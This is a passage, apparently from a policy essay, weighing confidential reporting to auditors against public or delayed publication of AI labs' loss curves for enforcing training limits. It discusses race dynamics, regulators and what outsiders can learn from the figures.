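| Reporting to an auditor | whether the lab is within the limit | the auditor | the auditor may depend on the lab for access |
| Reporting to a government | whether the lab is within the limit | officials, if they have the expertise | figures may leak, or officials may use them to take control |

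Confidential reporting to an auditor looks better for enforcing a limit. The auditor can examine the model, the test and the compute, including details that would help a rival. Other labs need to know only that nobody has exceeded the limit. This avoids much of the danger in the two-team example, which began when A and B learned exactly how close they were.

An auditor couldn't pass on only the reassuring news, though. If it reported a gap only when the gap was large enough to let the leader relax, labs would infer from its silence that the race was close.

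Publication also keeps a lab from giving investors one impression and regulators another. A lab that reports privately might try to look strong to the people buying its shares and weak to the people enforcing a limit, but it can't do both with a single public figure. thezvi thinks labs could easily game official risk reports, and says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another as its real policy.

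Confidential reporting also keeps the information from everyone else. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, had no inside knowledge but strongly suspected that METR had seen Anthropic's loss figures for its October assessment. If so, METR could use the figures in its judgement, but other researchers, legislators and the public learned nothing from them until December.

A lab could publish its loss curve after a delay of some months, and give an auditor the current figures along with the compute and methods behind them. Outsiders could then see whether progress was speeding up, while rivals would see only the lab's past position. The right delay is hard to choose. Six months would protect most of a typical lead, but OpenAI's loss fell further in 2026 than in the previous three years, so a curve that old could miss the acceleration that people most need to know about.
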